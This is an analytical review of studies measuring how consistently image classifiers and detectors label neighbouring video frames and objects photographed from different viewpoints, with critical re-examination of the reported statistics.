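Gu and colleagues divided the YouTube-BoundingBoxes videos into continuous shots of a single object and randomly chose one anchor frame from each of 56,209 shots. The anchor frames belong to 23 classes of unequal size. They used the five frames on either side of each anchor, at 15 frames per second, only to test stability.

The team trained twelve network architectures on the anchor frames, each once from random weights and once from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which gave 24 classifiers. Training on YouTube frames mattered because the accuracy of off-the-shelf ImageNet networks dropped by an average of 27% on this task. Using those networks would have mixed errors caused by unfamiliar images with errors caused by instability.

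Networks trained from random initialization had per-frame accuracies of 72.5% to 80.4%, and those pretrained on ImageNet had 83.9% to 88.7%. In both groups, conditional accuracy was highest for frames 1/15 of a second from the anchor and fell as the gap grew to a third of a second. Networks with higher per-frame accuracy also had higher conditional accuracy, and Gu and colleagues concluded that researchers who want stable classifiers should keep improving accuracy.

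Part of that relationship is arithmetic. If a network's errors on two frames were unrelated, its conditional accuracy would equal its per-frame accuracy, so a network with 88% accuracy would score 8 points higher than one with 80% without being more stable. Errors on neighbouring frames are closely related, which reduces this effect but still leaves the more accurate network with an advantage.

### Colour changes, small shifts and the effect of accuracy

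Suitable video is often hard to get, so Gu and colleagues looked for artificial changes that could replace it. They altered the anchor frames in ten ways, at five strengths each, and calculated how strongly robustness to each alteration correlated with robustness to video across the 24 networks. The correlation was 0.97 for small shifts, 0.96 for changes in colour saturation, 0.95 for hue and 0.93 for brightness. It was much lower for Gaussian noise (0.65), blur (0.50) and JPEG compression (0.40), and slightly negative for pixelation. They recommended small shifts and colour changes as substitutes for video.

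These correlations need careful interpretation because the 24 networks form two separate groups. Every network pretrained on ImageNet was more accurate than every network that wasn't. Any two measures that ImageNet pretraining improves will therefore correlate across the 24 networks, even if neither causes the other.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, repeated the comparison with a correction for accuracy. They collected 204 ImageNet networks and tested most of them on Shankar and colleagues' video frames. Using only networks without any special robustness training, they fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts worst-frame accuracy from accuracy on the anchor frames. A network's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

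$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{pm-}10}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{pm-}0}(f)\big)$$

pm-0 means the anchor frames alone, and pm-10 means the worst frame among the ten on each side of the anchor. A network with $\rho=0$ does as well on its worst frames as expected from its ordinary accuracy.

After this correction, the correlation between robustness to saturation changes and robustness to video was only 0.16 to 0.38, depending on the test set and on how the altered pictures were stored. For brightness it was 0.15 to 0.29. Taori and colleagues also trained a network on pictures with altered saturation. It lost only 1% of accuracy when they changed the saturation of test pictures, while an ordinary network lost 12%. On video, it lost 18% and the ordinary network lost 19%.

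Robustness to saturation is therefore a poor guide to robustness on video. It is still unclear whether robustness to small shifts, with its correlation of 0.97, is a better one, because Taori and colleagues' 38 artificial alterations don't include shifts. Differences in accuracy probably inflate this correlation too, but a shift at least resembles what a turning camera does to a picture.

### Pixel distances between neighbouring frames

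Gu and colleagues measured pixel distances with the maximum norm, which counts only the pixel that changes most. The average distance between neighbouring frames was 213 (standard deviation 49), far above the adversarial limit of 16, but a single moving edge is enough to produce a distance that large. Suppose a white wall with pixel value 240 meets a dark door with value 27 along an edge 100 pixels tall, in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. If the edge moves sideways by one pixel, 100 pixels change by 213 and the other 99.8% stay the same. The maximum norm is 213, but the average change over the whole picture is only 0.4. Neighbouring frames can therefore look almost the same despite the large distances, which show only that nearly every pair contains a sharp edge that has moved or a small spot that has changed brightness.

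The adversarial limit contained 1.6% of all pairs, but fewer than 0.01% of the pairs in which a network classified the anchor correctly and its neighbour incorrectly. The closest pairs therefore fail far less often than pairs in general. Many of these close pairs probably come from shots in which almost nothing moves.

### Reviewed frames and the worst of twenty

Gu and colleagues did not have anyone check the frames, so some of the errors they counted could come from a camera that swung away or an object that left the picture. Shankar and colleagues built two test sets to exclude such cases. They started with 1,314 videos from ImageNet-Vid and 2,467 of Gu and colleagues' anchor frames, and added up to ten frames on each side. Four reviewers then went through the resulting 71,660 pairs and removed those that were mislabelled or dissimilar.

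The review left 3,139 anchor frames, with a median of 20 nearby frames per anchor. ImageNet-Vid-Robust has 1,109 anchor frames and 21,070 nearby frames, and YTBB-Robust has 2,030 anchor frames and 36,827 nearby frames.

Most of the classifiers that Shankar and colleagues tested on these sets were trained on ImageNet's 1,000 narrow classes, but the videos have broader labels. The 30 classes of ImageNet-Vid cover 293 ImageNet classes, so a prediction of any fox species counts as correct when the label is "fox".

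According to its main text, the study tested 45 classifiers. The best was ResNet-152, a 152-layer convolutional network, after fine-tuning (further training) on video frames. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, it classified 84.8% of anchor frames correctly (95% interval 82.5–86.8%), but its worst-frame accuracy was 70.2% (67.4–72.8%). On YTBB-Robust, the figures were 92.9% and 84.7%.

This network correctly classified about 940 of the 1,109 anchor frames in ImageNet-Vid-Robust. For roughly 160 of those 940 (17%), it misclassified at least one similar frame within ten frames of the anchor. On YTBB-Robust, it did so for about 9% of the anchor frames it had classified correctly.

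Worst-frame accuracy rose almost linearly with anchor-frame accuracy. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network, fell from 49.4% on anchor frames to 32.0% on the worst frames, and that of a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet fell from 67.5% to 52.5%. The fine-tuned ResNet-152 was 35 points more accurate than AlexNet on anchor frames, but its accuracy still dropped by 14.6 points on the worst frames, compared with 17.4 for AlexNet.

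### How the errors cluster

If errors occurred independently in each frame, these worst-frame scores would be far lower. A classifier that gets 84.8% of single frames right would get 20 in a row right with probability $0.848^{20}$, or about 4%. For a classifier that gets 92.9% right, the probability would be about 23%. The measured values are 70.2% and 84.7%, so the errors are heavily concentrated in particular videos.

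If nearby frames are as hard as anchor frames, failing sets on ImageNet-Vid-Robust have an average of $20\times0.152/0.298$, or about ten, wrong frames. If errors were independent, nearly every set would fail, with about three wrong frames each. On YTBB-Robust, failing sets have about nine wrong frames, compared with two if errors were independent.

An average of ten out of 20 combines two kinds of video. In some, the classifier misnames the object in nearly every frame, as it might with an unusual breed of dog. In others, it names the object correctly in the anchor frame but fails in one or a few of the neighbouring frames. Only the second kind shows instability, and it accounts for most of the accuracy drop, because a video with a misnamed anchor frame already counts as an error before the neighbours are checked.

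### Why the two studies report different losses

Gu and colleagues' loss of about 3 points is for one nearby frame at a fixed distance, while Shankar and colleagues' losses are for the worst of about 20 frames. The two results are compatible. Suppose that after a correctly classified anchor frame, each of the 20 nearby frames has a 3% chance of being misclassified. The share of sets containing an error could then range from 3%, if the same videos fail at every position, to 60%, if every failure falls in a different video.

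The fairest comparison is with the fine-tuned ResNet-152 on YTBB-Robust, since Gu and colleagues also trained their networks on YouTube frames. Its figure of 9% is near the lower end of this range, as expected when errors cluster. The two studies therefore found much the same behaviour.

The choice of networks also widened the gap. Most of Shankar and colleagues' classifiers were trained without YouTube frames, and such classifiers had larger drops on YTBB-Robust. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet fell by 13.2 points there, compared with 9.4 points for one fine-tuned on YouTube frames.

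The human review made Shankar and colleagues' test easier, so it can't explain why they found the larger losses. Reviewers removed pairs of frames that really looked different. They also added missing labels, and a classifier could then answer with any of them. If a frame shows a person and a dog but was originally labeled only "person", a switch from "person" to "dog" counts as a failure in Gu and colleagues' test but not in YTBB-Robust.

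### A median that does not match the table

Shankar and colleagues state median drops of 16 and 10 points in both the earlier version of their paper and the one published in 2021 at ICCV, a computer-vision conference. The earlier version's appendix lists each classifier's drop, so anyone can recalculate the medians. For ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the 45 listed drops range from 12.6 to 20.4 points, with a median of 17.0, close to the stated 16.

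The appendix lists 60 classifiers for YTBB-Robust, with a median drop of 14.9 points. Only two lost less than 10 points, and 49 lost between 13 and 18. The conference version adds a few classifiers with small drops, but far too few to bring the median down to 10.

It is unclear where the 10-point figure for YTBB-Robust comes from. It may be the median of the five YTBB-Robust entries in the earlier version's main results table, which is 10.4, but that table shows only a few representative classifiers, and the same calculation for ImageNet-Vid-Robust gives about 15, not 16. A drop of 15 points summarizes the YTBB-Robust results better than 10, and it makes the two test sets look much more alike. The two best classifiers, both fine-tuned on YouTube frames, had smaller drops of 8 and 9 points.

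### Checks on other causes

Shankar and colleagues ran several checks to find out whether something other than instability produced the drops, most of them with the fine-tuned ResNet-152.

The human review reduced the drop from anchor-frame to worst-frame accuracy by less than 2 points on either set. It raised anchor-frame accuracy by 4.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.8 on YTBB-Robust, and it raised worst-frame accuracy by 6.1 and 6.6 points. Errors were more frequent in frames further from the anchor, both before and after the review.

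Frame rate could matter because ten frames span more time at a lower frame rate. The drop was 14.0 points at 25 frames per second, 12.8 at 29, and 16.6 at 30, so it was not largest in the slowest group. Each group has only about 300 to 400 videos, and differences of this size could easily be chance. The videos at 30 frames per second were also harder from the start, with 78.3% of anchor frames classified correctly, compared with about 87% in the other groups.

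Compression is harder to rule out. Video files store only a few frames in full (i-frames). A p-frame records changes from earlier frames, and a b-frame refers to both earlier and later ones. If compression damage caused the failures, the failures should disappear when the damaged frames are left out.

| Frames in the test | Anchor frames | Accuracy on anchors | Worst-frame accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
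| All | 1,109 | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 |
| Without i-frames | 1,104 | 84.7% | 70.3% | 14.4 |
| Without b-frames | 699 | 85.4% | 73.2% | 12.2 |
| Without p-frames | 415 | 83.9% | 73.7% | 10.2 |

Shankar and colleagues conclude that compression is not a significant cause, but the table supports a weaker claim. Removing p-frames shrinks the drop by almost a third, but it also leaves fewer nearby frames per anchor, which gives a classifier fewer chances to fail. The results don't separate the effect of compression from that of the smaller sets. Still, a drop of 10 points remains in the most favourable case, and networks trained on noisy or JPEG-compressed pictures had drops at least as large as the others.

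The failures also seem to have been spread across many classes. Lions and monkeys were especially hard on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, but the median drop across classes was 14.0 points, almost the same as the overall drop. On YTBB-Robust, the median drop was 6.7 points. Figures for single classes are unreliable because the samples are small. ImageNet-Vid-Robust averages about 37 anchor frames per class, and YTBB-Robust has only four of zebras.

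To test whether translating 1,000 ImageNet classes into 30 broad ones caused the drops, the team trained a ResNet-50 directly on the 30 classes. Its accuracy still fell 16.1 points, from 61.0% to 44.9%, so the translation is not the cause. Substantial drops also remained when all classifiers were tested on the same difficult frames instead of each one's own worst frame, so some frames are hard for many networks.

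None of these checks separates viewpoint changes from other changes in a video. The reviewers removed pairs with large changes but kept those in which the animal had moved a little, the focus had drifted or the light had shifted, and they did not record which of these small changes each pair contains. They also rejected pairs in which a distinctive feature was visible in only one frame, which excluded some of the larger viewpoint changes, such as a dog turning its face away from the camera. The drops measure how unstable classifiers are over about a third of a second of ordinary footage, and an unknown part of them is due to camera movement.

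### Flicker in object detection

Engineers say a detector flickers when it finds an object in one frame, misses or misnames it in the next, and then finds it again. Shankar and colleagues measured flicker in three detectors on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. YouTube-BoundingBoxes marks object positions only once per second, which is too seldom for this test. They scored each detector on finding and naming objects, and separately on finding them only. The scores are mean average precision from 0 to 100, first for the anchor frames and then for the worst nearby frames.

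| Detector | Finding and naming | Drop | Finding only | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 | 62.8 → 48.8 | 14.0 | 76.6 → 64.2 | 12.4 |
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 | 63.1 → 50.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 → 66.3 | 11.5 |
| R-FCN with ResNet-101 (smaller test set) | 79.4 → 63.7 | 15.7 | 80.9 → 70.3 | 10.6 |

When scoring ignored class names, between two thirds and nine tenths of the drop remained, so confusing one class with another explains only part of the flicker. The detectors also put boxes in the wrong place, as with an airplane and a motorcycle in the published examples. Naming errors contributed more for R-FCN than for the other detectors, accounting for about 5 of its 15.7-point drop.

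Flicker is most dangerous in systems that must act before the next few frames arrive. Shankar and colleagues write that flickering classifications reportedly led to fatal collisions, citing a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board on a collision between an automated test vehicle and a pedestrian. The problem has persisted beyond the detectors in the table. *Instant Video Models*, from December 2025, still lists object detection among the tasks in which consistency over time is a concern.

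### Later models on the same test sets

All the scores so far come from networks published between 2012 and 2019. *Self-Supervised Learning of Video-Induced Visual Invariances* (2019) tested a network trained on both ImageNet labels and video, and called robustness to the changes in ImageNet-Vid-Robust "extremely challenging".

The first large improvement came with CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, gives scores for two versions of it and two strong networks of the time. The percentages are accuracy on anchor frames and worst-frame accuracy, and "kept" is the second divided by the first.

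| Classifier | Scores from | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Kept | YTBB-Robust | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 2019 | 67.5 → 52.5 | 78% | 57.0 → 43.8 | 77% |
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video frames | 2019 | 84.8 → 70.2 | 83% | 92.9 → 84.7 | 91% |
| FixResNeXt-101 | 2021 | 85.8 → 72.2 | 84% | 68.9 → 57.7 | 84% |
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 2021 | 88.0 → 82.1 | 93% | 67.7 → 63.5 | 94% |
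| CLIP with a last layer trained on ImageNet | 2021 | 89.1 → 77.2 | 87% | 68.7 → 63.1 | 92% |
| CLIP given the class names | 2021 | 95.3 → 89.2 | 94% | 95.2 → 88.5 | 93% |

Given only the class names, CLIP lost 6.1 points on one set and 6.7 on the other, less than half the typical loss in 2019. In the conference version of their paper, Shankar and colleagues call CLIP significantly more robust and more accurate than any other model they tested.

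CLIP's lead in accuracy on YTBB-Robust comes mostly from using the test's own class names. With those names, its accuracy on anchor frames was 95.2%. When its last layer had to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, accuracy fell to 68.7%, about the same as for the other two networks from 2021. Taori and colleagues had already noted that the YouTube classes match ImageNet's poorly, and a model that accepts any class name avoids this problem.

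The smaller accuracy drop needs a different explanation, since a ResNet-50 trained on just the 30 test classes was no more stable than other networks. Language can't be essential, because EfficientNet-L2 learned from ImageNet labels and 300 million further images without captions, yet kept as large a share of its accuracy as CLIP did. A very large training set isn't enough, because FixResNeXt-101 learned from about a billion Instagram pictures and kept only 84% of its accuracy. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time on the two video sets, so it's unclear which of them made CLIP and EfficientNet-L2 more stable.

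CLIP's advantage also looks smaller in a later test. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, tested six smaller versions of CLIP on both video sets, this time with ImageNet's classes. They published only the average of anchor accuracy and worst-frame accuracy, so readers can't calculate the drop from one to the other. An average of 80% could mean a fall from 82% to 78% or from 90% to 70%.

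By this average, CLIP did better than ordinary ResNet networks. CLIP's ResNet-50 scored 56.7% on YTBB-Robust and 64.9% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, against 50.1% and 60.1% for the ordinary version. The order was reversed for vision transformers, a newer design that divides the picture into patches. The ordinary ViT-B/16 scored 64.8% on YTBB-Robust and 81.8% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, against 64.1% and 80.3% for CLIP's version. So when both must use the same class list, a good network trained on ImageNet can match a CLIP model of the same size.

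Wang and colleagues also suspect that CLIP's training data included some test pictures, or near copies of them. They tested this on ImageNetV2, a second test set for ImageNet classifiers. CLIP's accuracy fell when they removed images that closely resembled pictures in a public collection that forms part of its training data. OpenAI has not released the full training data, so the extent of any overlap with the two video sets is unknown.

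Researchers have since largely turned to other tests. *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (2024), for example, evaluates CLIP on ImageNet and five related test sets, none of which contains neighbouring video frames. The most recent scores on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust appear to date from 2024 and cover models released in 2021. The vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 are much stronger than CLIP in other respects and may well lose fewer than 6 points, but they seem to have no published scores on either set.

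## Evidence from objects photographed at known camera positions

Ordinary video shows that a classifier's labels change between similar frames, but not how many of these changes are caused by camera movement. To isolate that effect, researchers photograph a motionless object under steady light from positions chosen in advance. If a classifier labels the object correctly from one position and wrongly from the next, object motion and changes in lighting can't be the cause. Known positions also let researchers measure the viewpoint change in degrees. Several photographs from a single position give a baseline for how often the label changes when the viewpoint stays almost the same.

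Real datasets only approximate this design. Drone photos can be blurry, handheld cameras shake, and neighbouring camera positions are often much further apart than those of consecutive video frames.

### A drone at eight positions

For *Catastrophic Child's Play* (CVPR 2019), Ho, Leung and colleagues photographed objects with a small drone. It hovered at eight positions around each object and took 30 pictures at each position. With 20 objects in each of 23 classes, this produced 110,400 pictures of 460 objects. The classes all occur in ImageNet and include telephones, teapots, shoes and model trains. The team chose one position as the front of each object.

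*OOWL500* (Leung, Ho and colleagues, 2021) describes the equipment in more detail. The collection has 500 objects in 25 classes, 23 of which overlap with ImageNet, so the 2019 pictures are almost certainly part of it. The drone cost about $200 and steered by coloured markings on the floor. Green screens surrounded the object, and six ceiling lamps lit it evenly. At each stop the drone took five pictures per second, so the 30 pictures span about six seconds. Neighbouring stops are 45 degrees apart.

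Two pictures from the same stop differ only by what Ho and colleagues call camera shake. Two pictures from different stops differ by shake and by at least 45 degrees of viewing angle, which the researchers call pose variation. Comparing the two kinds of pairs therefore gives an estimate of how much the change of angle reduces classifier performance.

The drone's slight drift as it hovers changes the viewpoint, but pictures from the same stop also differ in motion blur, exposure and noise. Any of these differences could cause a wrong label in another picture from that stop.

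### What people noticed

Ho and colleagues wanted to test networks only on changes that don't confuse people, so they ran a memory test with paid online workers. A worker saw a front view of an object for 750 milliseconds, counted coloured dots as a distraction, and then saw another picture for 750 milliseconds. The worker then said whether it was the same picture or, in another version of the test, whether it showed the same object. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority answer was used.

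| The later picture | Judged the same picture | Judged the same object |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the earlier one | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Another picture from the same stop | 72.4% | 91.6% |
| A picture from a different stop | 7.5% | 81.5% |
| A different object | 0.2% | 1.0% |

These rates depend on the viewing time. In a pilot test with 350 milliseconds, workers recognised even an identical picture only 55% of the time, so Ho and colleagues chose a longer time. The test is also more lenient than a side-by-side comparison, since some pairs that workers took for the same picture look clearly different next to each other.

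For their main results, Ho and colleagues kept only the pairs that workers judged to show the same object. They assumed that people could name the object in the starting picture, so they set human accuracy on these pairs at 100%. But a person can match two pictures of an odd-looking radio without knowing that it is a radio. When Leung and colleagues asked workers to name the objects, the majority answer was right for 87% of the drone pictures and 88% of comparable ImageNet pictures. A figure near 87% is probably a fairer benchmark for the networks than 100%, although the 87% was measured on all the drone pictures, not just the accepted pairs.

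### Recognition rates after shake and after a change of position

The networks were AlexNet, ResNet-34 and VGG-16, convolutional designs from 2012 to 2015, trained on ImageNet pictures of the 23 classes. On average, they classified 73.7% of the pictures correctly after camera shake and 47.2% after a change of position. Pictures from all eight stops contain blur, so blur alone can't explain the 26.5-point difference, most of which must come from the angle.

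Ho and colleagues write that the relative drop in accuracy was nearly identical across the networks, but the drops in their supplement vary considerably. AlexNet scored 78.3% after shake and 40.0% after a change of position, a difference of 38 points. ResNet-34 scored 72.5% and 52.3%, a difference of 20 points. The supplement lists VGG-16 at 60.3% after shake, but the published average of 73.7% would be correct only if the score were 70.3%, so one digit is probably a misprint.

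In the supplement's results for the few pairs that workers judged to be the same picture, the networks scored 74.6% after shake and 77.6% after a change of position. A turn of 45 degrees or more therefore did not lower accuracy more than shake did when people failed to notice the turn, as can happen with a bowl that looks the same from every side. The 77.6% figure is uncertain because it comes from fewer than 500 pairs. Still, the comparison indicates that the large loss comes from turns that visibly change the picture. It is good evidence that these networks depended on viewing angle, but weak evidence about nearby frames.

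Ho and colleagues also ran a harder test, using whichever of five pictures was most likely to mislead the network. Accuracy fell to 51.3% for shake and 33.0% for changes of position. If errors were independent, the network would get all five pictures right only 22% of the time for shake ($0.737^5$) and 2% for changes of position ($0.472^5$). The errors therefore cluster on particular objects, as they do in ordinary video.

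Some pictures misled many networks. One pair of clock pictures from the same stop fooled 47 of 81 classifiers, including versions of the three networks with different training. Bottles, lamps and bowls caused the fewest errors, and telephones, books and model trains the most. Ho and colleagues attribute this to symmetry, since a bottle looks much the same from all eight stops. But they also found a similar ranking after camera shake, when the angle barely changes, so some of the classes may be easier to recognise.

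### Were the starting pictures classified correctly?

It is unclear whether the 73.7% is a conditional accuracy. Ho and colleagues define a starting picture as one that the network classifies correctly, but they describe drawing starting pictures at random from the 30 front views of each object, without checking that each network classifies them correctly. They also don't report accuracy on the starting pictures.

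The meaning of the result depends on whether the team discarded misclassified starting pictures. If it did, about a quarter of correct answers became wrong in another picture from the same stop. If it didn't, the starting pictures and the "shaken" pictures are both random front views of the same objects. The networks would then have scored about as badly on the starting pictures, and the 26.3% error rate wouldn't be evidence that shake has any effect. The gap between front views and other positions remains either way.

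Leung and colleagues removed this doubt in the later study by starting only from pictures that the network had classified correctly. For 10–20% of these, the network misclassified another picture taken during the same six-second hovering stop.

That is several times the loss of about 3% that Gu and colleagues found in YouTube clips. They compared frames at most a third of a second apart and had trained their networks on the same kind of video. The drone pictures were much less like the training data of Leung and colleagues' networks, which classified 79% of ImageNet test pictures correctly but only 33% of the drone pictures. Many of their correct answers on the drone pictures were therefore probably close to being wrong.

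Recognition fell by more than 50 points between the front and the worst position. Leung and colleagues defined the front of each class as the position where the networks recognised it best, so part of this decline follows from the definition.

### Movements that did not transfer on iCubWorld

The iCubWorld Transformations dataset can be used to compare kinds of movement, whereas the drone study compares positions. In the dataset, a person shows objects to a robot, and each sequence contains mainly one kind of movement. Pasquale and colleagues trained a classifier on one kind and tested it on each of the others.

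They used networks trained on ImageNet only to compute features, and trained a simple classifier on these features to distinguish 15 classes. They trained the classifier on seven objects per class and tested it on an object left out of training. They repeated this ten times with different test objects. They used only pictures from a single day to keep the light as constant as possible.

The classifiers did well only on movements in their training. After training on objects that turned within the image plane, they did poorly on objects that turned in depth. This is unsurprising, because turning an object in depth reveals new sides of it.

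The failures among the simpler movements are harder to explain. Turning an object in the image plane, moving it nearer and carrying it past a new background all leave the same side facing the camera. ImageNet contains objects of many sizes against many backgrounds, so Pasquale and colleagues thought the networks might already have learned to ignore such differences. But a classifier trained on one of these movements did not reliably recognize objects under the others. Classifiers trained on the matching movement did well on the same test pictures, so the unfamiliar test object can't fully explain the failures.

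Increasing the training data from about 150 pictures per class to about 1,050, or from one picture every 0.9 seconds of a sequence to eight per second, barely raised accuracy, even on the movement used for training. The extra pictures lie between pictures the classifier already had and apparently added little useful information. Pasquale and colleagues conclude that the networks' features are mostly robust to small viewpoint changes but not to large ones.

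This conclusion concerns average accuracy, which would hardly change if a classifier failed on one or two frames of every sequence.

Extra frames did help when the task was to recognise individual objects. Pasquale and colleagues trained classifiers to tell 50 objects apart, such as one book from another, with either 10 or 150 frames per object. Training on more frames of one movement improved recognition during all the other movements. Telling similar books apart depends on small details that may be visible only from certain angles.

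Classifiers trained on the mixed sequence, in which the person moved the object freely, performed well on every kind of movement. The experiments date from 2017, and their newest network was ResNet-50.

### Unstable views at five-degree steps

Michalkiewicz and colleagues studied much smaller changes of angle in a December 2024 paper, which they presented at ICCV in October 2025. They used product spins from Amazon-Berkeley Objects, photographed at 5-degree steps, and hand-held videos from CO3D. They tested nine models: CLIP, SigLIP, DINO, DINOv2, DreamSim, ConvNeXt, DeiT III, a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and a vision transformer trained with sharpness-aware minimization.

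A view counted as unstable if its instability score was above the 97th percentile for that model and dataset. A program then grouped the unstable views by feature similarity into two clusters. The tighter cluster consisted largely of accidental viewpoints, such as a painting seen edge-on. The other contained mostly unusual views, such as a high-backed cushion seen from an uncommon angle.

CLIP then had to classify each view by comparing it with the class names. Many product categories in the Amazon collection overlap, so Michalkiewicz and colleagues prefer to count a view there as correctly classified if its correct class is among the five closest matches.

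| Type of view | CO3D, top label | Amazon products, top label | Amazon products, top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 78.6% | 40.2% | 68.7% |
| Unusual | 68.5% | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| Accidental | 48.4% | 0.8% | 3.0% |

CLIP's accuracy was therefore lowest at the viewpoints where its features change fastest. Of the other models, only SigLIP has a built-in way to use class names, so the team also trained a single extra layer for each of the nine models, with the data split by object. Every model was most accurate on stable views and least accurate on accidental ones. On the Amazon products, accuracy ranged from 90% to 99% for stable views, 73% to 90% for unusual ones and 63% to 80% for accidental ones.

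These figures don't show how the models rank in robustness, because the 3% of views that count as unstable differ from model to model. On CO3D, SigLIP lost less than 1 point on its unusual views, while DeiT III lost 21.5. SigLIP may be more robust, or its unusual views may have been easier.

The figures also compare one group of views with another, so they aren't conditional accuracies and don't measure how often a correctly classified view lies 5 degrees from a misclassified one.

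The results illustrate how a classifier can have high average accuracy and still do badly from some angles. On CO3D, unstable views would lower CLIP's overall accuracy by at most 0.03 × (78.6 − 48.4), or 0.9 points, even if all of them were accidental. But in a spin of 72 views, 3% is about two views per object, and they are unevenly distributed. In the examples Michalkiewicz and colleagues show, a wooden side table has no unstable views, and a painting has two, one at each edge-on position.

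CO3D separates viewpoint from other causes of instability less cleanly than the product spins do. In some of its unstable views, something temporarily blocked the object or the camera lost focus. Others show objects upside down.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues also found that a program can often detect an unstable view from that view's features alone. It was right for 82–97% of the product views and 72–77% of the CO3D views, depending on the model. These rates are useful only if the test had similar numbers of stable and unstable views, because on the full collection a program that labelled every view stable would be right 97% of the time.

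### When the picture itself is ambiguous

Some instability is unavoidable. A painting, a mirror and a shelf can all appear as a thin vertical strip when seen exactly edge-on, and the picture doesn't contain enough information to tell them apart. A small turn of the camera brings the front of the painting into view, so the features of any useful model should change quickly. In another of Michalkiewicz and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model built on CLIP, describes a dresser seen from an accidental viewpoint as a book. A person who saw only that picture might make the same mistake.

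CLIP's higher accuracy with an extra trained layer doesn't show that the products are recognisable from accidental views. With the layer, CLIP classified 63% of these views correctly, compared with 0.8% when it had only the class names. But a trained layer can also learn which products usually look like a thin strip in this collection. If most of those products are wall art, "wall art" is a good guess even when the picture is ambiguous.

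The border between accidental and unusual views is also uncertain. A human annotator marked 1,000 product views as accidental and 1,000 as not accidental. The models' groups matched these labels in 78% of cases on average, from 69% for CLIP to 88% for DINO. When the researchers counted every unstable view as accidental, the average match rose to 90%. Many views that a person would call accidental must therefore have been grouped as unusual. Some of CLIP's errors on "unusual" views are probably on pictures that nobody could identify.

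Michalkiewicz and colleagues tested whether different models have trouble with the same views. For each pair of models, they divided the number of views in a given group for both models by the number in that group for at least one, which gives 1 if the groups are identical and 0 if they share no views. The average across pairs was 0.99 for stable views, 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for unusual views.

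Two models that each call 97% of views stable must score at least 0.94, so the 0.99 is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. The scores for accidental and unusual views are more informative. If two models' groups are the same size, a score of 0.52 means that they share about 68% of their accidental views, and 0.12 means that they share about 21% of their unusual ones. Randomly chosen groups this small would share almost no views.

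This pattern fits the proposed difference between the two kinds of instability. An edge-on painting hides its front from every model, but whether an angle is unusual depends on the pictures a model has learned from. Combining models could therefore help with unusual views, because one model may succeed where another fails. DreamSim, which combines CLIP with other models, was among the more stable models in the study. Combining models cannot recover what an accidental view leaves out, so the best a classifier can do with such a view is report low confidence or wait for another frame.

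### Phone videos in MVImgNet

*MVImgNet* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is much larger than these collections and includes a test of consistency across views. About 1,000 people filmed everyday objects with their phones, usually for around ten seconds and over about 180 degrees. After checking, the collection had 219,188 videos.

The team trained ResNet-50 in several ways and evaluated each version on MVImgNet's test images. They report accuracy and the variance of the network's scores, where lower variance is meant to indicate more consistent answers across views.

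| Training pictures | Accuracy | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 53.1% | 0.207 |
| ImageNet, plus one frame per video and four artificially altered copies | 71.5% | 0.105 |
| ImageNet, plus five widely spaced frames per video | 77.2% | 0.103 |
| ImageNet, plus five consecutive frames per video | 77.3% | 0.102 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that multi-view pictures make a network more consistent. DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, also improved, with accuracy rising from 48.8% to 73.9% and variance falling from 0.225 to 0.122.

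Most of the improvement, though, can be explained by the network becoming familiar with phone footage and with MVImgNet's classes, only 65 of which overlap with ImageNet's. Training on one frame per video with artificial alterations, which gives the network no second viewpoint of any object, produced 18 of the 24 points of added accuracy and nearly all of the reduction in variance. Real additional views contributed about 6 points of accuracy and very little to the reduction in variance, and their spacing made almost no difference.

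A test with another collection supports this reading. When Yu and colleagues trained the network on ImageNet and CO3D instead, it reached 91.3% on CO3D but only 57.9% on MVImgNet, with a variance of 0.188. The MVImgNet result is close to that for ImageNet alone, although CO3D also shows every object from many sides. If training on CO3D had taught the network a general ability to recognise objects from any angle, it should have done better on MVImgNet.

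The returns from adding more videos diminished quickly. According to the *Supplement for MVImgNet* (2023), accuracy rose from 75.0% with 20,000 videos to 77.5% with 120,000, while the variance fell from 0.119 to 0.101.

The team also tried training without class labels, starting from a network called MoCo-v2 and training it to give similar features to two frames of the same video. This targets consistency across views more directly, but the gains were small. Accuracy rose from 70.3% to 71.2%, and the variance fell from 0.098 to 0.086.

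The variance is hard to interpret because Yu and colleagues do not specify whether they calculated it within each object's views or across all objects combined. The largest possible variance for scores between 0 and 1 is 0.25, when half are 0 and half are 1. If 0.207 were the typical variance within one object's views, the score would have to swing between almost 0 and almost 1 as the camera moved. Such a high value is more plausible if the calculation combines all objects, because easy objects get high scores and hard ones get low scores. A combined variance would fall whenever hard objects became easier, even if the scores were no steadier from one view to the next.

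### Fifteen-degree steps and newer models

The most recent results on MVImgNet, from December 2025, include models as new as DINOv3 but measure segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to a class. Lilova and colleagues grouped views of objects from 15 categories by angle, in steps of 15 degrees from 0 to 90. They stored the features of image patches from some angles, along with each patch's correct class. They then labeled new views by finding the most similar stored patches and using their classes.

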